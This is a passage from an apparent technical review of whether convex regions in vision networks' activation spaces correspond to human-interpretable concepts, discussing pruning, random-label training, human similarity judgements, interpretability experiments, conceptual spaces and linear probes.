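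These savings are large, but it isn't clear how much of them is due to convexity. The study cut the four 12-layer networks at every second layer in turn and retrained them to recognise words. Three of the four did best with eight layers, the number chosen using the convexity rule. But with only four or six layers they still reached 96% to 98%, so a cruder rule such as "keep half the layers" would have worked nearly as well. The pruned networks were also trained with a higher learning rate than the full ones, which may explain some of the gain in speaker identification.

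The score is still useful for pruning, because pruning doesn't require that a person could understand the network's concepts. An engineer only needs to know where in the network the classes become easy to separate, and convexity appears to be a reasonable guide to that.

### Other evidence about the shape of class regions

Most of the convexity measurements come from the Danish group and its collaborators. *Into the Rabbit Hull* cites their results in support of its own convex decomposition of DINO but does not replicate them. The group has published its scoring code as a package, nnconvexity, which should make it fairly easy for others to score newer image networks.

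*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) found a more mixed result in a text network. Fine-tuning gathered the classes into more coherent regions, but these regions were still scattered over disconnected areas. This agrees with the Danish group's explanation for imperfect graph scores.

*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) tested whether the decision regions of six ImageNet classifiers have holes. Each of 6,000 trials attempted to build a surface between points of the same class without leaving that class. The method started with a simple patch that blends the corner points. Wherever the patch entered another class, the method divided it into smaller pieces and adjusted them. Every trial succeeded, which suggests that the regions have no holes, at least where the study tested them.

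The first patch was good enough in only 6.5% to 41.5% of the trials, depending on the classifier. A patch that blends its corners lies inside any convex region that contains them, so in most trials the region was not strictly convex. According to the study, these percentages should not be read as the share of a region that is convex. Regions in a network's late layers may also have a different shape. Still, a network can evidently classify photographs well with regions that depart a good deal from convexity.

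## Does a convex region mean an interpretable concept?

Vision networks keep many classes in roughly convex regions, but this doesn't mean that people can understand the concepts in those regions. No published study seems to have tested that directly. The closest evidence is on how convexity relates to a network's agreement with human judgements of similarity. Convexity and agreement rise together in the early layers, but can move in opposite directions in the late layers.

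### Natural, convex and interpretable

Whether a concept is natural depends on people in general, and whether it is convex depends on the space. Whether it is interpretable depends on the particular person and network, because that person must be able to predict how that network will respond.

A natural concept can mislead people about what a network will do. Everyone understands "apple", but someone who uses that concept to predict the behavior of a network that has learned "fruit bowl" instead will make wrong predictions.

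An interpretable concept doesn't have to be natural. Children don't pick up "immature granulocyte" as they learn to talk, but a pathologist could probably predict which blood cells an accurate network will put in that class. Most other people couldn't, so a concept can be interpretable to one person and not to another.

Convexity and interpretability can occur in any combination:

| Concept | Convex? | Interpretable? |
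|---|---|---|
| "Zebra", in the last layer of an accurate classifier | yes | yes |
| A random group of photographs, in the last layer of a network that has learned to pick out that group | yes | no |
| "Badly exposed photograph", along a brightness axis | no | yes |
| The same random group, in a network that has never learned it | no | no |

Suppose a network represents brightness on a scale from 0 to 100 and rejects photographs below 20 or above 80 as badly exposed. The concept "badly exposed" isn't convex on this scale, because it includes photographs at 10 and 90 but not one at 50, halfway between them. A person could still learn the concept from a few examples and predict the network's decisions. The concept would be convex on an axis for distance from the ideal brightness, but the network may not have such an axis.

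### Networks trained on random labels

Randomly grouped photographs are the clearest evidence that convexity isn't enough to make a concept interpretable. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each training photograph in CIFAR-10 one of the ten class labels at random. The image classifier Inception learned 100% of these labels, but it was right on only 9.78% of new photographs, no better than guessing. A larger version learned 95.2% of about a million random ImageNet labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still takes results like these to show that deep networks are not limited to simple rules.

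By the softmax theorem, each random class has a convex decision region in the space just before the final linear layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, that region contains every training photograph in the class and no others. But the photographs share only a randomly assigned label, so no description of the class would help a person predict its members.

The graph score may not avoid the problem. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports that networks large enough to fit random CIFAR-10 labels showed neural collapse, just as they do with real labels. The graph score for the training photographs should therefore be high too.

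Scoring new photographs with data labels would reveal the problem, because random labels would bring the graph score close to chance. With model labels, which the Danish group used in 2023, the Euclidean score in the final space wouldn't reveal it, because the network's own classes are always convex there.

Earlier layers may be more informative. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that these networks still learn something about the images, which can help them when they later learn real labels. Their later layers become specialised, which can hinder that later learning. If random classes turned out to be as convex as real ones at some layer, convexity at that layer would be weak evidence of meaning.

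### The odd-one-out task

Dorszewski and colleagues compared convexity with human judgements from THINGS, a collection of more than 26,000 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each judgement, a person looked at photographs of three different objects, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and picked the odd one out. Picking the candelabra implies that the cat and the dog are more similar to each other than to the candelabra.

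The collection has over 4.7 million of these answers, a small sample of the 1.06 billion possible triplets reported in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*.

People often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives "knife, table, candelabra" as an ambiguous case. If 60% of people chose the table, 25% the knife and 15% the candelabra, a network could match at most 60% of the answers, by always choosing the table. To estimate this limit across the task, the researchers who ran it collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets. The best possible accuracy was 67.22%, give or take about one percentage point, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

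A network can do the same task using its activations. For two activations x and y, the cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = (x·y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine similarity of two images' activation vectors is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Dorszewski and colleagues first subtracted the average activation, then found the most similar pair in each triplet. The remaining image is the network's odd one out. The network's agreement with people is the share of people's odd-one-out choices that it matches.

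A network can have highly convex classes without agreeing with people about which of three objects is the odd one out, and the reverse is also possible. Dorszewski and colleagues illustrate this with apples, lemons, cars and airplanes. If each kind of object forms a tight cluster, but the apples are next to the cars and the lemons are next to the airplanes, every class is convex. Yet the network's odd one out from an apple, a lemon and a car would be the lemon. If instead the apples and lemons are mixed together, far from a mixture of cars and airplanes, the odd one out would be the car, which most people would also choose. But paths between apples would run through lemons, so "apple" would have a low convexity score.

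### Convexity and agreement across layers

Dorszewski and colleagues calculated agreement with people after every layer of the ViT, BEiT and data2vec networks, and compared it with the average graph score of the 27 THINGS categories.

Agreement peaked around the middle layers in both the pretrained and fine-tuned networks. Convexity also rose through the first half of the layers, where its correlation with agreement was 0.91. In the second half, the correlation was 0.4 for the pretrained networks and −0.54 for the fine-tuned ones, because in the fine-tuned networks convexity kept rising while agreement fell.

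Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that the early layers build concepts, and that human-like similarities help with this. Later layers prepare for the network's task. A classifier has to separate cats from candelabras, but keeping cats closer to dogs than to candelabras doesn't help it do so. Fine-tuning can therefore make the classes more convex without preserving the relations people notice between them.

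The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. Both measures rise with depth, and any two quantities that do this will be correlated, just as a child's height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so they don't provide independent evidence.

The relationship disappears when we compare different networks at the same depth. The published figures for the last layer give a correlation between convexity and agreement of about −0.03 across the six pretrained networks and 0.07 across the six fine-tuned ones. Of the pretrained networks, the large ViT had the highest convexity, 58.7%, but its agreement was only 34.5%, barely better than guessing. Six networks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but these results give no reason to expect one.

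The study also averages convexity over all 27 categories, so it can't show whether the network represents the more convex categories in a more human-like way. A test of individual concepts would need that comparison.

### Changing one to see if the other follows

Dorszewski and colleagues also tried to raise agreement directly. They left the network as it was and fitted an affine map to a layer's activations, choosing the map that made the human answers most probable. For a triplet of images i, j and k, the model's probability that people will see i and j as the most similar pair is

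exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

where S is the dot product of two transformed activations. A penalty on large weights discourages overfitting. The average changes across the six networks, in percentage points, were:

| Layer | Pretrained: agreement | Pretrained: convexity | Fine-tuned: agreement | Fine-tuned: convexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +4.9 | +1.7 | +5.0 | +1.6 |
| Middle | +9.7 | +0.4 | +9.1 | −2.2 |
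| Last | +13.7 | +3.1 | +14.1 | −2.5 |

In the last layer of the pretrained networks, convexity rose in five cases out of six. Dorszewski and colleagues take these results, along with those for the first and middle layers, as a sign of a causal relation. The evidence from the middle layer is weak, because the average gain of 0.4 points is small compared with the standard deviation of 2.6 between networks. In the fine-tuned networks, large gains in agreement went with slightly lower convexity in the middle and last layers.

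If the fitted map is invertible, this experiment could not have changed Euclidean convexity, because such maps preserve it. Yet agreement with people rose by 13.7 points on average. Two spaces can therefore have the same Euclidean convexity but very different agreement with people. Unlike Euclidean convexity, the graph score can change when the space is stretched.

The gain in agreement is hard to interpret. For a layer with 768 dimensions, the map has about 590,000 adjustable numbers, and that flexibility can hide differences between networks. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this with 20 vision networks in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They fitted a linear map from each network to the THINGS answers and used the fitted map to generate artificial answers. They then fitted all 20 networks to each set of artificial answers to see which predicted it best. The network that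 had produced the answers was the best predictor less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets for fitting. High agreement after fitting is therefore not strong evidence that a network's original space resembles the human one.

Fine-tuning provides a test in the other direction, because it reliably raises convexity:

| Network | Agreement before fine-tuning | Change in agreement | Change in convexity |
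|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 34.7% | +6.6 | +16.0 |
| ViT large | 34.5% | +10.0 | +9.6 |
| BEiT base | 37.0% | +1.3 | +44.3 |
| BEiT large | 37.0% | −0.7 | +51.5 |
| data2vec base | 41.2% | −7.4 | +26.1 |
| data2vec large | 41.8% | −6.4 | +14.1 |
| Average | 37.7% | +0.6 | +26.9 |

After fine-tuning, the large BEiT had the biggest gain in convexity, more than 50 points, but its agreement with human similarity judgments fell slightly. Both data2vec networks became much more convex and clearly less human-like. Fine-tuning changes many things besides convexity, so this doesn't prove that convexity has no effect on agreement. But it does suggest that training a network to have convex classes doesn't guarantee human-like similarities.

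### Agreement is only a stand-in

Even if convexity and agreement always rose together, this wouldn't show that people understand convex concepts, because a network can pick the same odd one out as a person for a different reason. Given a banana, a lemon and a hammer, a person might pick the hammer because it isn't food, while a network might pick it because it isn't yellow. Someone who assumed that the network recognised food would wrongly expect it to pick a yellow hammer too. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found that people relied mostly on what objects are, whereas networks relied mostly on how they look.

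People can also understand concepts that they wouldn't use to judge similarity. If a network grouped photographs by watermark, its groups would match people's similarity judgments poorly, but the concept would be easy to interpret.

Agreement is also an average over all triplets, so it describes a whole layer rather than a single concept and hides differences between concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks represent some of the qualities behind people's choices, such as those related to food and animals, much better than those related to sport or royalty.

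### Testing whether people understand

A more direct approach is to show people what activates part of a network and ask them to predict its response to a new image. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) did this for 767 units in nine networks. A unit is a neuron or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images activated it more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

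The new images in this test were the ones with the most extreme activations available. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, performance fell sharply. This matters because convexity concerns everything between two members of a concept, and a person may recognise the clearest cases without being able to predict the ones in between.

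These results also show that Euclidean convexity can't explain why people understand some units better than others. In the activation space of a unit's own layer, the points that activate the unit above a given threshold lie on one side of a flat boundary, so they form a convex region. This is true of every unit, including units that respond to unrelated things. Yet Zimmermann and colleagues found that people could predict some units' responses considerably better than others', even within one network.

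They also found that networks with more human-like decisions did not have more interpretable units. They measured how consistently networks and people classify the same images, which differs from the odd-one-out task. Still, this result is another reason not to treat similarity to people as a measure of interpretability.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-choice test. People can sometimes get the right answer by working out what a unit does not respond to. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have been right half the time, but they scored 60% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a version of ViT. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original experiment, at 83% against 80%, but ViT's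 score was further above its new baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. After seeing images that activate a feature, some participants clicked on the part of a new image that they thought would activate it. Others described the feature in their own words.

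The clicking score depends on how strongly the feature responds at the chosen point compared with the rest of the image. A point with an average response scores 0.5, and the point with the strongest response scores 1. Suppose the average response is higher than the response at 70% of the points. If a participant clicks on a point with a stronger response than 85% of the points, the click scores 0.75, because 85% is halfway between 70% and 100%.

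The study analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. The clicking scores, where 50 is chance, ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a ViT trained with class labels. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though its clicking score was the lowest, so confidence is not good evidence that someone understands a feature.

Studies that rely on ratings alone don't test whether a person can predict anything. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at visualisations of features and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each was interpretable. Such ratings may still be useful for finding promising features.

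The test in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is closer to what interpretability requires. Its 21 participants named the concept behind a feature, then predicted whether the feature's response to parts of new images would be low, medium or high. But the test covered only two features, one for leafless branches and one for water, and still took participants 25 minutes on average.

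Other tests measure whether people find a group of images coherent. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), participants looked for an intruder among image segments that otherwise belonged to one concept. They also named concepts and said whether they agreed with other people's names. They agreed less about concepts involving dog breeds. This kind of test would suit concept regions well because it works on any group of images, even one that no single unit represents.

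Human experiments are expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) puts the cost of Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment at $12,000 and uses image-similarity measures to imitate the participants. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) calculates how clearly a unit's images share a theme and compares the results with human judgements. Researchers could also test convexity as an automatic measure by comparing it with human judgements.

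### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared convexity scores with any of these human tests. Colin and colleagues provide an indirect link. Across six networks, they found that those with higher agreement on THINGS also had more interpretable features, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between agreement and the clicking score. Agreement about fine visual similarities did not correlate significantly with interpretability, which suggests that broad categories matter more.

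This is some support for using odd-one-out agreement as a stand-in, but six networks is a very small sample. The study also tested 27 correlations between interpretability and other properties, so one or two could have reached significance by chance.

The link to convexity is even weaker. If convexity correlates at 0.4 with agreement, and agreement correlates at 0.84 with interpretability, the correlation between convexity and interpretability in the same sample could be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.83. Colin and colleagues also looked only at the final representations of their networks, and convexity and agreement diverge in late layers.

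A better reason to expect some connection is that training on labels might improve both convexity and interpretability. Fine-tuning on class labels made networks more convex, and in the study by Colin and colleagues, the ViT trained on labels was more interpretable than the four networks of similar size trained in other ways. But the best predictor of interpretability across the networks in that study was whether a feature responds to a small, well-defined part of the image. The convexity scores for BEiT and data2vec come from activations averaged over the whole image, and averaging discards much of that information.

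The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could cluster images by their activations and choose pairs of clusters that are equally large and compact but have different graph scores. They could then show people a few images from each cluster and ask them to describe the concept and pick out other members. Some of the test images should come from the shortest paths between the examples, because a convex concept would include them. Clusters of random images would show how well people do by guessing.

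Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in one network would cost about $25,000, or less than $4 per unit. At that price, testing 200 clusters would cost about $700. If people understood the more convex clusters better, we would learn something from convexity that we don't learn from size and compactness.

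## Convexity over known dimensions of colour, shape and size

Gärdenfors states his criterion for spaces whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and size, but the axes of an activation space are neurons. A concept can therefore be convex among a network's activations without being convex in any space that reflects human perception. To address this, some researchers derive the dimensions from human judgements and train a network to place new images in the resulting space. Concepts can fail to be convex in that space, so convexity is a meaningful test there, but networks don't yet place images accurately. Other researchers build a network with one axis for each domain. This works well for simple drawings, but the concepts are convex by design.

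### A shape space from similarity ratings

Shape matters most for nouns like "apple", but Gärdenfors could not test convexity there because nobody had mapped the domain. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2021) describes a first map, which Bechberger had made with Scheibel. It covers 60 line drawings of everyday objects from twelve categories, such as birds, buildings and insects. The objects look alike in six categories and vary in the other six. Sixty-two people rated the visual similarity of all 1,770 pairs of drawings, and multi-dimensional scaling turned the average ratings into coordinates in spaces of one to ten dimensions. Three to five dimensions gave the best balance between compactness and fidelity to the ratings.

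People also rated each drawing's aspect ratio, orientation and line curvature. Each quality corresponded to a straight direction in the space. Categories whose members look alike filled small convex regions that didn't overlap.

This is the nearest thing so far to a test of Criterion P for shape, and the prediction held. But there were only about five drawings per category. By Cover's formula, a hyperplane in four dimensions can produce half of all the possible divisions of ten points into two groups, so it would mean little if one pair of categories didn't overlap. Several categories are less likely to be separate by chance. The ratings also covered only the 60 drawings, so they show that no appliance lies among the birds, but not that every shape between two birds would look like a bird.

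### Training a network to find the coordinates

Multi-dimensional scaling can't place a new drawing without new ratings, so Bechberger and Kühnberger trained a convolutional network to predict the coordinates. Because sixty drawings are far too few to train it, they made 2,000 copies of each at different sizes and positions, and gave the network a second task with 82,500 sketches from public collections. One version of the network sorted these sketches into 277 classes, and the other redrew them from a compressed description. The researchers kept all copies of a drawing on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the network was never tested on a drawing it had trained on.

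The best results for the four-dimensional space were as follows. The numbers are shares of the variance in the coordinates that the network explained:

| How the network learned the coordinates | Sorting sketches | Redrawing sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map fitted afterwards | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Both tasks learned together | 0.58 | 0.42 |

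The best result was 0.61, for a two-dimensional space. Bechberger and Kühnberger call this "clearly not good enough for practical applications" and point to a similar project on 360 rocks that reached 0.77. In the four-dimensional space, their best network missed the true position by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.99 for always guessing the centre. An error that large could place a bird outside the small region where the birds lie. If a concept then failed the convexity test, the cause might be errors in the predicted coordinates.

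The linear map is less accurate than joint training, but it is a fairer way to test an existing network because it leaves the network unchanged and keeps straight lines straight. The 0.52 figure therefore indicates how much of the human shape space a linear map can recover from a network that learned only to sort sketches. Joint training changes the network, so a convexity test would then examine a network that had learned human shape coordinates.

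*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* combines the two approaches on a larger scale. The study fitted an affine map from one network's activations to the THINGS odd-one-out answers, then used the adjusted network's judgements to retrain others. One network that had placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours or textures placed them near other animals after retraining. The retrained networks also did better in 32 of 40 tests with one labelled example per class. Gärdenfors would expect a more human-like space to help with learning from few examples, but the study measured accuracy, not convexity, so the gain may have another source.

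### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

The THINGS answers can also supply dimensions for many domains at once. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* gives every object a score of zero or more on each dimension and chooses the scores that best predict which objects people will pair. It favours mostly zero scores, because a typical object has only a few notable properties. The human answers produced 68 dimensions. The study also generated 20 million answers from the activations of VGG-16, an image classifier, and those answers produced 70 dimensions. People labelled some of these 70 dimensions "round", "green" or "stringy".

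A linear map from VGG-16's second-to-last layer explained more than 75% of the variance in each of the network's 70 dimensions. That is much better than the result for shape, but these dimensions were derived from the same layer's activations. They match the human dimensions less well. The best-matched pairs correlated at up to 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the rest. Even a good match could be misleading, since some animals scored very low on the network's version of an "animal" dimension, while cages and mesh scored high.

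The convexity test would not reveal this problem. As with single units, everything above a threshold on such a dimension forms a convex region, so the network's "animal" region would pass even though it includes the cages. People need to know which property the dimension tracks.

These dimensions also differ from Gärdenfors' quality dimensions. Suppose green and orange each have their own dimension, so that a green object is at (1, 0) and an orange one is at (0, 1). The point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), would suit an object that is partly green and partly orange, such as a carrot with its leaves on. In Gärdenfors' colour domain, the point halfway between green and orange is yellow, which is neither. This is the usual reason for rejecting "green or orange" as a natural concept, and it doesn't apply when the two colours have separate dimensions.

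In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 networks and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. They then showed people the 64 highest-scoring images for each of 1,059 dimensions. People found no common theme in 78% of the dimensions that networks shared least, compared with 4% of the most widely shared.

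Removing an unshared dimension damaged the description of a network's similarities about as much as removing a shared one. Much of the distance between two activations may therefore reflect differences that people can't name.

Whether a dimension recurs in other networks is therefore an alternative to convexity as an automatic sign of interpretability, and unlike convexity, it has been compared directly with human ratings. The ratings are a fairly weak measure, though, because the participants saw only the highest-scoring images and didn't have to predict anything.

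### Building the domains into the network

In *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations*, Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017) made an early proposal to learn the dimensions with InfoGAN, an image generator that learns to make pictures from a few input numbers so that a second network can recover those numbers. With handwritten digits, the numbers had controlled properties such as rotation and stroke thickness. Training on black shapes against a white background might therefore yield dimensions for shape alone, while a fixed formula would supply the colour dimensions. The paper reported no experiments, and the method would not force a number to match a quality that people have a name for.

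Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues used labels to do that in *The Conceptual VAE* (2022). A VAE, or variational autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder that redraws the image from them. Each image in the study showed a single shape, with three possible colours, sizes, shapes and heights. The compressed space had one dimension each for colour, size, shape and position, plus two for anything else.

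The encoder gives each image a Gaussian, or bell curve, on every dimension. Each word, such as "red", also has a Gaussian on the dimension for its domain. Training on an image with the labels "red, small, circle, top" works like this:

1. The encoder produces the image's Gaussians.
2. The decoder redraws the image from a point sampled from them, and the training penalises any difference from the original.
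3. The training also penalises any mismatch between the image's Gaussian for colour and the Gaussian for "red", and does the same for the other three words.

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the words' Gaussians together. To name the colour of a new image, the model picks the colour word whose Gaussian is the closest match.

After training on 3,000 images, the model correctly named the colour and shape of all 300 test images, the size of 99% and the position of 97%. In a harder version, each of the 12,000 training images had only one label, and accuracy was still at least 92% in every domain. The model also put the sizes in order, with "small" centred at −0.93, "medium" at −0.20 and "large" at 0.56, although the labels don't contain that order. When Shaikh and colleagues used seven colours, the model arranged them as blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow and green.

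This is impressive for a model that started with its words in random positions, but its distances don't always match human ones. On the shape dimension, the circle lies between the triangle and the square, so the easy concept "shape with corners", which covers the triangle and the square but not the circle, isn't convex. Many languages have a single word for blue and green, and that concept wouldn't be convex either, because red lies between them on the colour dimension. Hue is a circle, so no single line can keep all neighbouring hues together, and Shaikh and colleagues accept that colour needs more than one dimension.

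### Crisp and fuzzy concepts

The successor to this work, Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, distinguishes crisp concepts from fuzzy ones. A crisp concept is a convex region. A fuzzy concept C gives each point a degree of membership between 0 and 1, such that for any points x and y and any t from 0 to 1,

C(t·x + (1 − t)·y) ≥ C(x)^t · C(y)^(1 − t)

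If one shade is red to degree 0.9 and another to degree 0.4, the shade halfway between them must be red to at least √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The rule also makes the set of points with at least a given degree s convex. If x and y both have a degree of at least s, any point between them has a degree of at least s^t · s^(1 − t), which is s.

A Gaussian with its peak scaled to 1 always obeys this rule, so the Conceptual VAE cannot represent a non-convex concept, whatever labels it gets. Suppose someone labelled small and large objects "extreme" and medium ones "ordinary". The model would have to cover both ends of the size dimension with one wide Gaussian, or learn a different dimension on which small and large objects lie together. The encoder is flexible enough that it might well learn such a dimension. High accuracy therefore shows that convex concepts are sufficient for these images, but not that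 they are necessary. A more informative test would train the model on both conventional and contrived labels and compare how many images it needs for each.

Tull and colleagues also used the mathematics of quantum theory to build a model without convex concepts. In this model, two points can each fit a concept to degree 1/4 while a point between them doesn't fit it at all. The model still learned to separate the concepts within each domain on the same kind of images, so convexity isn't essential for learning them.

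The built-in domains were not perfectly separate either, since in one training run the size dimension also encoded some information about colour. Because each word has its own Gaussian on its own dimension, the Conceptual VAE can't express correlations between domains, such as bananas getting sweeter as they turn from green to yellow.

### "Small and red" as a box

A combination of concepts from two domains shows what has to happen for convexity to carry over from qualities to neurons. In the images that Shaikh and colleagues generated, small objects have sizes from 0.10 to 0.17. Red covers a tenth of the hue circle, half of it on each side of pure red. If we multiply the numbers by 100 and count hue from pure red, an object is small and red when

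10 ≤ size ≤ 17 and −5 ≤ hue ≤ 5

These limits describe a rectangular box, which is convex. It contains an object of size 10 and hue −5 and another of size 17 and hue 5, and it also contains the point halfway between them, with size 13.5 and hue 0.

Now suppose a network has two neurons, with activations size + hue and size − hue. The two objects are at (5, 15) and (22, 12), and their midpoint is (13.5, 13.5). Half the sum of the activations gives the size, 13.5, and half the difference gives the hue, 0, so the midpoint still represents a small red object. The box is still convex along straight lines, but because it is now tilted relative to the axes, it is no longer convex under the Manhattan measure.

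The same concept can stop being convex with different neurons. If the first activation is size and the second is hue + size², the hue is the second activation minus the square of the first. Two pure red objects (hue 0) of sizes 10 and 17 are then at (10, 100) and (17, 289). Their midpoint is (13.5, 194.5), where the hue is 194.5 − 13.5² = 12.25, which is yellow in the seven-colour version of the images.

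"Small and red" is guaranteed to stay convex if size and hue are each a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, which is the same condition as for "red" alone. Any point between two members then has a size between 10 and 17 and a hue between −5 and 5. The behaviour of the network's other neurons makes no difference.

There is some reason to expect networks to develop this kind of structure. A network may need to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a small red object after seeing only large red ones and small blue ones. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) show that, under standard training, it can do this only if its activations are a sum of separate components, one for each concept, at right angles to each other. A change in size then can't disturb hue, unlike in the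 yellow example. "Small and red" is convex as long as "small" is convex within the size component and "red" within the hue component, which is much like Gärdenfors' requirement of one convex region per domain.

Uselis and colleagues found this structure only partly present in the DINO family of networks and in the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn to match images with captions. Networks with more of this structure were better at recognising new combinations.

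### Does "three" have a single direction?

A quality with a clear direction in one kind of image may have a different direction in another. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh tested 46 vision networks for this in *Do vision models know that three is three?* (October 2026). For number, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-generated spheres.

Within each kind of image, they paired pictures of two with the most similar pictures of three and calculated the difference in activations for each pair. If these differences point the same way, the change from two to three has a direction. The researchers then checked whether the average direction from one kind of image, such as digits, also fitted the differences in another, such as fingers. They did the same for nine other changes, including these four:

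| Change | Tests that found a direction within one kind of image | Tests that found it shared between kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that age and object type transfer well because the visual clues stay the same. Wrinkles, for example, indicate age in both faces and hands. A handwritten digit and a hand share no such clue. The direction from a "2" to a "3" may represent only the difference between two written shapes, so finding it doesn't show that the network has any notion of number.

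The type of training also mattered. A CLIP network had a shared direction for number in all 12 comparisons between kinds of image, while a network trained on class labels had one in only 4. But directions can be shared in this statistical sense and still be far apart. The differences between CLIP's representations of two and three fingers had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 with their own direction and 0.26 with the direction from digits. Dividing 0.26 by 0.74, to allow for the noise in individual pairs, puts the two directions about 70 degrees apart.

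A concept can be convex even when the network represents it along different directions for different kinds of image. Suppose one neuron's activation equals the value of a written digit and is zero for hands, while another's equals the number of raised fingers and is zero for digits. A written three is at (3, 0) and three fingers are at (0, 3). The activations add up to 3 in both cases, so the region where the sum is between 2.5 and 3.5 is convex and contains every three and no other number. "Three" passes the test, although the network has no single dimension for number. Someone who had studied only digits would conclude that the first neuron stands for number and wrongly expect it to respond to hands.

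A researcher can catch this by using the direction from one kind of image to classify images of another kind. Sonthalia and colleagues found that doing so worked better in networks whose directions agreed more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for number.

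## Half-spaces, cones and convex hulls in concept-finding methods

Most methods for finding a network's concepts fix the shape of a concept's region in advance. A linear probe, for example, always gives a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary and is always convex. The convexity therefore comes from the method and is not evidence about the network. A stronger recent hypothesis is that vision transformers build their activations out of convex regions. Its proponents cite Gärdenfors in support, but their evidence also fits other shapes.

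### Linear probes and concept vectors

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects images with and without a concept and records their activations in one layer. Training finds a list of weights v and a constant b such that v·z + b is positive when the activation z comes from an image with the concept, and negative otherwise. The vector v, called a concept activation vector or concept vector, is perpendicular to the boundary where v·z + b = 0 and points towards the side where the concept is present.

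The half-space v·z + b > 0 and its complement are both convex, so a linear probe for "red" makes "not red" convex as well. Gärdenfors' criterion doesn't require this, and "not red" isn't convex in colour space, because red lies between purple and orange. A half-space is also unbounded, so an activation always counts as a stronger example of the concept when it moves further into the half-space.

The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, with many more directions than neurons. The directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and each activation is a sum of only a few of them.

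Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) still rely on this hypothesis in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They get a vector for "forest" by averaging CLIP's representations of captions about forests. They measure the strength of "forest" in an image by the cosine similarity between this vector and the image's activation, which is positive on a half-space. They first subtract the average activation, so the projections onto any concept vector average zero. Some images will then almost certainly have a positive strength for "forest", even in a collection without trees.

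A probe can also find the wrong concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on ResNet50, an image classifier, for 148 kinds of object, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, as Cover's formula predicts for 100 points in a space with far more than 100 dimensions. On new images, the probes averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

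They then trained a second set of probes without any examples of the concepts. For "horse", the positive examples were 50 pictures without horses that the original probe had mistaken for pictures of horses. The new probes still recognised their concepts 74% of the time. The old and new concept vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar settings.

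Much of a probe's accuracy can come from things that tend to appear with the concept, such as fields and fences with horses. The half-spaces for "horse" and "places where people keep horses" are both convex, so convexity doesn't help us tell which concept the probe has found.

### Concepts that no flat boundary can separate

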